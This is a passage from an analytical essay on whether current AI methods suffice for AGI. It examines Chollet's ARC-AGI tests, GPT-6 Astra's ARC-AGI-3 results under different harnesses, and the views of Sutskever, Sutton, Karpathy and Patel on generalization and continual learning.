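Chollet thinks that deep learning is good at only one of the two kinds of abstraction that such puzzles need. The first is comparing things by measurable similarity. A network that has seen many cats can quickly place a new cat close to them, even if it looks somewhat different. The second is recognising that two things have the same structure even if they look nothing alike, as when a programmer realises that the same procedure can sort names and prices. According to The Decoder, he thinks deep learning models often fail at tasks of this second kind, such as sorting lists or manipulating symbols exactly.

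Programs capture exact structure well, but finding the right program is hard. If a puzzle needs a program of ten steps, and each step could be any of 100 basic operations, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only about 10 million programs would remain, which a computer can check easily. Chollet therefore wants to combine neural networks with program search. In his proposed system, a network learns reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and keeps them in a library. When a new problem arrives, the network identifies promising pieces, and a search procedure assembles them and tests the results. Useful pieces go back into the library, so the system improves as it solves more problems.

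Early results supported Chollet's argument. The winner of a 2020 ARC competition, which drew 913 teams, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through programs made of hand-written operations. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, solved none.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The foundation later renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1, after artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Language models made very little progress on the test for four years, and by 2024 GPT-4o had reached only 5%. That year Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that whether the best LLMs would soon solve the test was an empirical question, but that he doubted scaling them would be enough.

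In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's training puzzles. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet wrote that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

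Chollet did not conclude that scaling had worked. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released after announcing o3's scores, was a much larger model but did not reason before answering, and it scored only about 10%. According to The Decoder, Chollet put o3 in a different category, "test-time adaptation", because it in effect wrote a new program for each puzzle in the form of a chain of thought. In 2025 he still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (abstract of Chollet 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*). The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 supports his view of pretraining on its own. But current methods also include reinforcement learning and reasoning, and with these a language model solved most of a test on which pretraining alone had made little progress.

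ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. It also uses grids, but its puzzles combine several rules, so a solver has to put familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 scored 1–2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September 2026 scores had risen to 95.0% for that model, 92.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

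According to Summify's summary of a March 2026 talk, Chollet attributed the rise to reinforcement learning and to systems that check their own answers, much as coding agents do. He thought that models could solve ARC-AGI-2 this way without necessarily becoming more intelligent in his sense. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also credits much of the models' high scores on both tests to the software around them.

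Chollet may be right that training on many similar, automatically scored problems can raise a score without improving general ability. But by his own definition, ARC-AGI-2 was supposed to rule that out by making every puzzle new. If a system can pass without general ability, the test measured that ability poorly, and the earlier low scores were weaker evidence for his case than they seemed.

### ARC-AGI-3

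The third test, released in March 2026, replaces grids with small games. ARC Prize's designers made 135 by hand, each with several levels of rising difficulty, and published 25. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to press buttons, see what happens, figure out how the game works and what counts as winning, and then apply this to the next level, which may add something new. At launch, humans scored 100% and the best AI models 0.26%.

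The human figure of 100% means that humans can solve every game, not that everyone who tried a game solved it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people beat each game. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only six of twelve solved another.

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on both completing levels and using few actions, according to Agentpedia. At launch, ARC Prize squared the ratio of human to AI actions, so an agent that took ten times as many actions as people needed to complete a level got 1% for it. The models that scored below 1% may therefore have completed more than one level in a hundred.

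Counting actions fits only part of Chollet's definition. The number of actions a player needs is a measure of experience, but the score leaves out an AI model's training on trillions of words, and perhaps on many similar games. Chollet was aware of the problem. In a February post, later quoted in a Hacker News discussion of Astra's launch, he warned that scores would "go up fast" if large companies started to target the test directly, as they had with ARC-AGI-2.

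The first failures looked much as Chollet's theory would predict, since he thinks deep learning's weakness is that it judges by likeness instead of structure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a button did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned within six moves how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but never combined them to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, apparently because of how it looked. In a third game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

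### Astra's results and its symbolic notes

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, less than six months after the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another. In the second setup, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, from a pool of around 500 members of the public. Leaving out the people who gave up probably makes it a stricter standard.

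ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI. It thought that even an AI that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. This turned out to be true of brute-force methods but not of the best models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. While playing, it recorded the state of the game in its own compressed mix of algebra and code. In a game with extending arms, one line read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two of the mechanisms in three steps. Other lines listed which screen position operated which control, or the player's coordinates, direction and load at a given turn. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and denser with information.

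Astra went further when it could run code. PRO-LONG, a research setup that tested ARC-AGI-3 early on, gave it a protected environment for writing and running programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat, for the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is close to what Chollet had proposed, in which a neural network suggests programs, and programs are kept or discarded based on the results of running them. ARC Prize counts such results separately because the people it tested had no computer to write programs on.

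### What separates the two scores

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is minimal and treats every company's models alike. It shows the model the game, receives an action and asks again. Between requests it throws away the model's private reasoning and keeps only what the model has written in its visible notes. The model might then have a record of moving a purple block but not of what the move was meant to test. OpenAI, whose models were struggling with the harness, examined it in July 2026 and found that it also dropped the oldest part of a long conversation. Noqta puts the cut-off at about 175,000 characters.

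The provider adapter, which ARC Prize used for the higher score, works the way OpenAI's own products do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the two changes: the model keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, the system summarises the old part instead of deleting it. ARC Prize cannot read the summary or the reasoning. The adapter does not provide a method for solving the games or any information about them.

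With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort, and the 99.9% run also cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). On the games that both setups solved, the adapter used about half as many tokens. With no reasoning effort, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain at that setting probably comes mostly from keeping the history of the game.

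### Whether the ability lies in the model or the software

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the sceptical case. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness. TNW also notes that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at full effort, so the software mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

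But Sol scored far below 99.9% with the same two changes. On the public games, they raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the unpublished games, OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored about 30% with them, according to a note on the company's scorecard that intenex quotes. Astra was therefore much better than Sol in either harness, and TNW was wrong to deny the model credit in its headline.

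These are the main results for different combinations of model and software. Anyone designing a harness can study the public games, so they are a weaker test than the unpublished ones.

| Model | Software around it | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | standard harness | unpublished | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rodionov's agent | public | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard harness | unpublished | 7.8% |
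| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard harness | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | reasoning and history kept | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | Bedi's agent | public | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard harness | unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | provider adapter | unpublished | 99.9% |

Some of this software supplies much more than a memory. Sergey Rodionov's agent had the model write a working program that imitated the game, simplify it at regular intervals, and check that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov (2026) acknowledges in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that combining the three techniques left it unclear which of them was responsible. Nine days before Astra's launch, Bedi (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-Arcade* that an agent running GPT-5.6 had achieved a perfect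 score on the public games. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to completing every level.

Schema, an earlier specialised harness, belongs with these. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the PRO-LONG research, which found that Schema and another specialised harness, WorldModeler, scored similarly to PRO-LONG but used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens. PRO-LONG saved tokens by keeping the history in an external log and looking up only the relevant parts, so the quality of the memory evidently affects the cost as well as the score.

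ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, and that a shared interface makes models comparable. It also had reason to distrust specialised software, since one custom harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, according to Noqta. If people have to redesign the software whenever the problem changes, they are doing some of the adapting that the test is supposed to measure.

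The objection is much weaker against the provider adapter. A human player remembers from one move to the next what they were trying to find out, and nobody regards this as outside help. A model that loses its reasoning after every move plays under a restriction that the human participants did not have. So the 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, while the 62.7% measures how well it copes when it has to write everything important down. Rodionov's and Bedi's results show that models available before Astra could already model unfamiliar games if a person told them how to organise the work. The very low scores of March 2026 thus made the models seem to lack more than they did. Astra added the ability to do most of this organising itself.

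Whether the results come from the model or the software matters little for automated research, because a company can use any combination of the two that works. The amount of human work needed for each new kind of problem matters more, and it fell a lot between spring and September, at least for problems resembling these games.

### Two readings of Astra

The simplest reading is that current methods have acquired the ability that Chollet said they lacked. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions no separate component for searching through programs. A network trained in these ways learned to form exact rules about unfamiliar games and to write them in symbols. If this reading is right, the ability appeared as developers continued to improve existing methods, and nobody had to discover a conceptual shift and build it in. Whether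 such an addition counts as a new paradigm also depends on how one describes the earlier advances in AI.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of LLMs, sees it as a win for the opposing view. For nearly a decade he has argued, often to a hostile reception, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world alongside neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates such models in some of its most impressive work.

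Marcus has a point, since many enthusiasts for scaling had dismissed symbols as a relic of 1980s AI. But a system can use symbols even if its designers didn't give it a symbolic mechanism, just as people do algebra with neurons and paper. Astra's notes show that it uses symbols, but not what produces them. Marcus himself regrets how little the public knows about the way the system works. To support his stronger claim, that neural networks need an added symbolic component, he would need evidence that OpenAI had built one.

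Either way, the result weakens the argument that automated research saves little time. If ordinary training produced the symbols, sceptics have lost one of their best candidates for the missing idea. If OpenAI did add a symbolic mechanism, researchers found and built it while scaling up, and it is now part of current methods. Chollet's theory has held up better than the forecasts people based on it. He was right that solving new problems takes exact, program-like abstraction as well as pattern recognition, but the results count against the further assumption that a language model could not learn this kind of abstraction.

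Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and nobody knows the answer. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where a computer can check the answers. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten hard tasks, and as far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had done any of them.

### How Chollet changed his forecast

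Chollet has said publicly that progress surprised him, though secondhand reports go further than he did. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which drew on an article in The Decoder, reported that he had brought forward his forecast for AGI. His own post, which a user copied into the Hacker News discussion, is about his forecast for ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out, he had predicted that a frontier model would solve it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. Astra did so in six months, and he wrote that progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people, and that the new models would challenge views they had formed by using older ones.

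Chollet gives no date for AGI here. Being wrong by a factor of two about one test also doesn't imply that AGI will take half as long, particularly since his original answer depended on how hard companies tried. OpenAI says the two changes in its harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this covers only the software, not what Astra was trained on. Still, this is the second time, after o3, that a result on his own test has led Chollet to raise his expectations, and both times the model came from the line of development he had doubted.

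### What the tests leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim it is AGI. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation is now considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

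The games also reveal little about lasting learning. A player has to carry what it learns from one level to the next, and Astra does this well through its notes and preserved reasoning. But its weights stay the same, so playing one game does not make it better at the next. In Chollet's design, the growing library of program pieces would provide that improvement. Bedi's project contains a crude version of such a library, in which agents that had solved a game wrote a manual for others. With GPT-5.6's manuals, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42%, slightly above Bedi's human baseline of 95.4%. But the manuals covered the same games that Flash then played, so its score does not show that they would help with new ones.

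Open-ended innovation is the omission that matters most to the argument about automated research. An ARC game is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because a designer has made sure that it has a solution. The player doesn't know the goal at first, but the game confirms when the player has reached it. Working out hidden rules from a few well-chosen experiments is a large part of normal science, and Astra now does it more efficiently than most people, at least in small worlds that respond immediately. The chemists who studied oxygen faced a harder problem, because part of the advance was to stop trusting their standard test for the goodness of air. To demand the same thing, an ARC game would have to show players a misleading score and let them win only by working out a better way to keep score.

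## Sutskever's "age of research" and the case from poor generalization

Chollet thinks models lack one kind of abstraction. Ilya Sutskever makes the broader complaint that they generalize far worse than people at almost everything. He helped build the methods he now finds insufficient. He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist. NVIDIA (2026) credits him with leading the research behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which plans to build a safe superintelligence without selling weaker products first.

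### From research to scaling and back

Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, the transcript of a November 2025 podcast interview, contains Sutskever's argument at length. From 2012 to 2020, he said, AI was in an "age of research", in which people tried many ideas to see what would happen. GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the size of its training run, then began an age of scaling that lasted until about 2025. Companies liked the low risk of scaling, since a larger pretraining run would reliably produce a better model, while a research team might find nothing. Sutskever thinks this period is ending and that the field is returning to research, "just with big computers".

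One of Sutskever's reasons is that pretraining data is finite. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can still use more computation for reinforcement learning after that. Sutskever had heard that companies already used more computation for it than for pretraining, but he noted that a model learns relatively little from each long attempt at a task.

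Sutskever also said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make models different, but he does not believe it would transform everything. He gave no calculation. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold increase will take just under three years, so nobody will have tested his prediction until about autumn 2028. Even then, people may dispute the result. Sutskever said that if someone finds a much more productive way to use the same computers, it becomes ambiguous whether to call that scaling.

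### The two students

Sutskever's main evidence is the gap between how well models do on difficult tests and how they perform in use. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. He suspects that companies cause part of the gap by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the public tests they want to do well on. If models generalized well, this would do little harm, because the skills they learned would carry over to other work.

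Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, he said, but are more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

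Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one at university, but he did not explain the difference. The analogy also leaves out an economic advantage of software. A person who needs 10,000 hours to learn a job is an expensive employee, but a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Slow learning then matters much less, if 10,000 hours of practice material exist. No such material exists for developing a new theory of learning, so poor generalization would hold back original research more than it would hold back routine work.

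### Why he points to mathematics and coding

Evolution is the obvious explanation for human learning, and Sutskever accepts it for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and seen little variety. On this view, LeCun's teenage driver starts with much inherited knowledge.

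But evolution cannot have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people learn them quickly and reliably, Sutskever argues, they probably have a better general method of learning, not just complicated inborn assumptions. Patel notes that models already surpass the average person at both subjects, but he thinks people still seem better at learning them. Sutskever's argument is also about learning, so the models' achievements do not refute it.

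One weakness of this argument is that mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as judging quantities, following a path through space and understanding language. People also invented its notation and teaching methods, and kept the ones that worked for human students. Some of the apparent power of human learning may therefore come from centuries of adapting mathematics to the people who learn it.

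### What a value function would add

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces an answer. A grader then scores the answer, and training applies that score to every step. The model learns nothing until the end, and when an attempt fails, training discourages the sensible steps along with the mistake.

A value function is a learned estimate of how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. If V(s) is the estimate in situation s, and a move leads to situation s′ with an immediate reward r, the training signal for that move is

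δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a model is trying to prove a theorem and V estimates its chance of success at 0.6. It spends a thousand steps on one approach and finds that it doesn't work, so the estimate drops to 0.1. If we treat the whole detour as one move with no immediate reward, δ is −0.5. The model can learn to avoid that approach without first finishing the proof. Sutskever's own example is chess, where a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

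Patel pointed out that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, had found such estimates hard to learn because a half-finished attempt can develop in so many ways. A programmer, for example, may start with a wrong idea and then correct it. Sutskever expects deep learning to overcome this difficulty. But he also said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, just more slowly. His account implies that a value function would save computation but would not fix generalization.

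The human value function interests Sutskever because it is so robust. A learner driver senses immediately how badly a lesson is going, without a teacher's score. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions may be part of our value function, and that evolution hard-coded them. This is slightly at odds with his argument from mathematics, because an inborn value function is itself a prior that could help with any subject. He could reply that this prior is fairly simple and that engineers might be able to copy it.

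### What he withholds

When Patel asked how developers should change their training methods, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He sees people as proof that better generalization is possible. His one technical reservation is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. Until then, he predicts, current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", although companies may still earn enormous revenue from them. The system he has in mind resembles a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. His forecast is not quite a forecast of transformative AI, because AI could change the economy a great deal even if no one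 built such a system.

Sutskever supports the first two premises of the argument about automated research, that current methods stall and that a basic idea is missing, but he did not claim that AI systems could never find it. When asked about a million copies of himself working on AI research, he said returns would diminish because research needs people who think differently from one another. He believes models from different companies are so alike because the companies pretrain them on the same data. He suggested that competition might help, since an agent that can see what the others are trying has a reason to try something else.

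His description of good research offers the sceptic more support. He said a researcher needs a strong belief about how things ought to be, drawn from simplicity, beauty and a correct understanding of the brain. Without that belief, a researcher whose experiment failed would not know whether to keep looking for a bug or give up on the idea. An agent whose training rewards quick experimental success would probably learn to give up too early. Developers could reward persistence instead, but they would need examples of persistence that eventually succeeded, which take years to collect.

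### Learning from experience

The formula for δ comes from temporal-difference learning, a method invented by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Like Sutskever, Sutton thinks current networks generalize poorly, but he has a more basic objection to LLMs. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns to predict what will happen. An agent can discover that it was wrong by acting and seeing the result, but a model that imitates text has no such check while people use it. Sutton also does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world.

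Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to meet Sutton's objection, since the model has a goal and a proof is either right or wrong. He replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. He concedes a lot with this distinction, because machine learning research involves both activities. An agent that trains a small network and measures its error is learning from the consequences of its actions.

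Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, had published a more constructive version in April 2025, in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to operate in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and to use sensors and tools as well as text. They also want rewards to come from measured effects. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months rather than from an expert's opinion of whether its advice sounds good. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, went far beyond human data in this way. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

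Silver and Sutton's essay also contains one of the clearest arguments that imitation cannot produce a conceptual shift. They wrote that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world. If that is right, an AI system that only imitates will be limited to the ideas of its own period. By the same argument, a system that runs experiments and learns from them need not be limited in this way, and companies now train models by reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks.

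Sutskever disagrees with them about human data. He values pretraining because it captures much of what people do and think without anyone having to choose the data. Self-play, in which an agent improves by competing with copies of itself, appealed to him because it needs computation but no data. He now considers its traditional form too narrow, suited to skills such as negotiation and strategy. Silver built his reputation on self-play. He led AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the rules alone and surpassed programs built on human knowledge.

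Sutton has since moved closer to the mainstream in one respect, now saying that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). In July 2026, he left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build a system that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

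### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel also expects a delay, in his case because LLMs do not learn on the job as people do. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending many hours trying to get LLMs to edit transcripts and choose clips for his podcast. Their first attempts were passable, but they did not improve with feedback as a human assistant would over six months. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing notes for the next student. No student could learn to play Charlie Parker just by reading the notes, however good they were.

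Patel thinks the missing ability is continual learning. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, which is near the early end of Sutskever's range. Sutskever agrees that continual learning matters, but they differ about what would follow from it. Patel suggested in the interview that copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and pool what they had learned, which would amount to superintelligence even if the model never improved its own code. Sutskever expected companies to specialise, because each would have spent a lot of computation becoming excellent at something. Patel replied that a single company could have a copy learn each job. Sutskever called the argument valid but said that his intuition went against it.

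Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving programme, told Patel in October 2025 that useful AI agents would take about a decade. He said they lacked, among other things, continual learning, reliable use of computers and the ability to handle more than text, and he described these problems as difficult but tractable. At Tesla he had seen how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product, because each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

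Karpathy was as critical of reinforcement learning as Sutskever. He compared learning from a single final score to sucking supervision through a straw. But he rejected Sutton's picture of animals that learn almost everything from experience. He attributed a newborn zebra's ability to run within minutes to evolution. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a model a starting point for learning.

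Karpathy's position shows that a case for a long timeline need not rely on the second premise. If agents need ten years of work on memory, data, software and reliability, AI systems that do this work faster would shorten the timeline. Karpathy doubted at the time that they could, because he had found coding agents good at standard code and poor at anything unusual while writing a small language-model project. But he was judging the tools of late 2025, not arguing about what current methods could eventually produce.

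### The AAAI survey

Doubts about scaling are widespread among researchers. For a report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people and asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Among the respondents, 67% worked at universities and 19% at companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), and about 53% were from North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report, written by 24 experts, lists several gaps in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, lasting memory of particular events and an understanding of cause and effect.

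The survey is good evidence that LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever are not alone in their view, but weaker evidence that they are right. The respondents answered by March 2025 at the latest, when reasoning models were only a few months old, and few of them trained the largest models. The question also did not separate those who expected a new paradigm from those who, like Karpathy, expected many repairs. Someone who thought that scaling needed only a better memory system could have answered "unlikely".

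### The gaps in 2026

How far models trail people in sample efficiency depends on which part of their learning is counted. A thirteen-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while LeCun's figure for a large model, 20 to 30 trillion tokens, is about 200,000 times as much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, showed that developers could reach the same prediction error with about a fifth of the data by using more computation, penalising large weights more heavily and combining several models. In early 2026, participants in the open contest NanoGPT Slowrun cut the data needed to about a tenth by refining known techniques, though they used small models and 100 million tokens. A tenfold reduction eases the data shortage that Sutskever described, but it closes very little of the 200,000-fold gap between models and people.

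The gap in learning efficiency between models and people looks quite different if we count only what happens after training. GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person who completed them, so Sutskever's claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people is hard to maintain for tasks of this kind. An AI system doing research would benefit mainly from efficiency after training, because it has to learn as much as possible from a few experiments, and its developers have already paid for the pretraining.

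People often confuse two obstacles to continual learning. One is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task damages what the network learned before. The other is loss of plasticity, where the network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024 by training ordinary networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, but the published experiments were mainly about plasticity.

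*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, deals with forgetting more directly. Their method gives a language model a demonstration to help it answer, then trains the same model to answer the same way without the demonstration. Because the model learns from text much like its own, its weights have to change less than if it copied the demonstration word for word. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. The researchers still chose the skills and supplied the demonstrations, whereas an employee who learns on the job has to notice what is worth learning, over months and with vague feedback.

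Developers can also give the model a better memory without changing its weights. A comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply to Sutton, argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system, not necessarily of the LLM. The manuals in Bedi's ARC-AGI-3 project, which helped a cheaper model master the same games, are surprisingly close to Patel's saxophone lesson. Notes can evidently pass on a skill when its rules can be put into words. Patel's example still applies to skills that are hard to describe, which may include research taste.

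The evidence about transfer from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after such training. With enough attempts, the models solved at least as many problems before the training as after it, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Astra's success on unpublished games shows that a newer model can apply what it learned to rules it has not seen. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar games Astra practised on, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles Sutskever's first student or his second.

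### What SSI and Ineffable Intelligence have shown

Sutskever said in 2025 that SSI had enough computation to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November 2026 the company had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, paper or demonstration. It had raised about $8 billion by then and employed roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

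The most encouraging sign came in July 2026, when Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to supply enough hardware to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and Nvidia said it had made the deal after seeing some of that research. Nvidia's judgement is some evidence that the research is promising, although Nvidia also profits when AI companies buy its chips. If Sutskever has found his principle, much of the search is already over, and automated research could speed up the remaining work.

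In August an investor said SSI would launch its first language model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, a form of continual learning. No launch followed, and nobody has confirmed that the model can do this.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has also published nothing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first round of investment in European history. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write as investors that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pretraining. FutureSearch expects the first public result around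 February 2028 and thinks it will most likely involve games or simulated environments. If so, Ineffable will be relying on the kind of simulator that Sutton thinks is too simple.

Junhyuk Oh, who in 2025 was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, leads Ineffable's reinforcement learning work. Kahn takes Oh's appointment as a sign that the company will automate part of its own research. Silver agrees with the sceptics that the field needs a different way of learning, but he seems to expect AI to help find it.

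## The case that current methods are enough

Several leaders of the companies that train the largest models think the field already has the learning methods it needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017. Under this hypothesis, clever new techniques matter much less than computation, plenty of good and varied data, long training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and a few tricks to keep the arithmetic stable. He said pretraining and reinforcement learning both have such objectives, and that results from both improve steadily with more training. He gave about a 90% chance that within ten years this approach would produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

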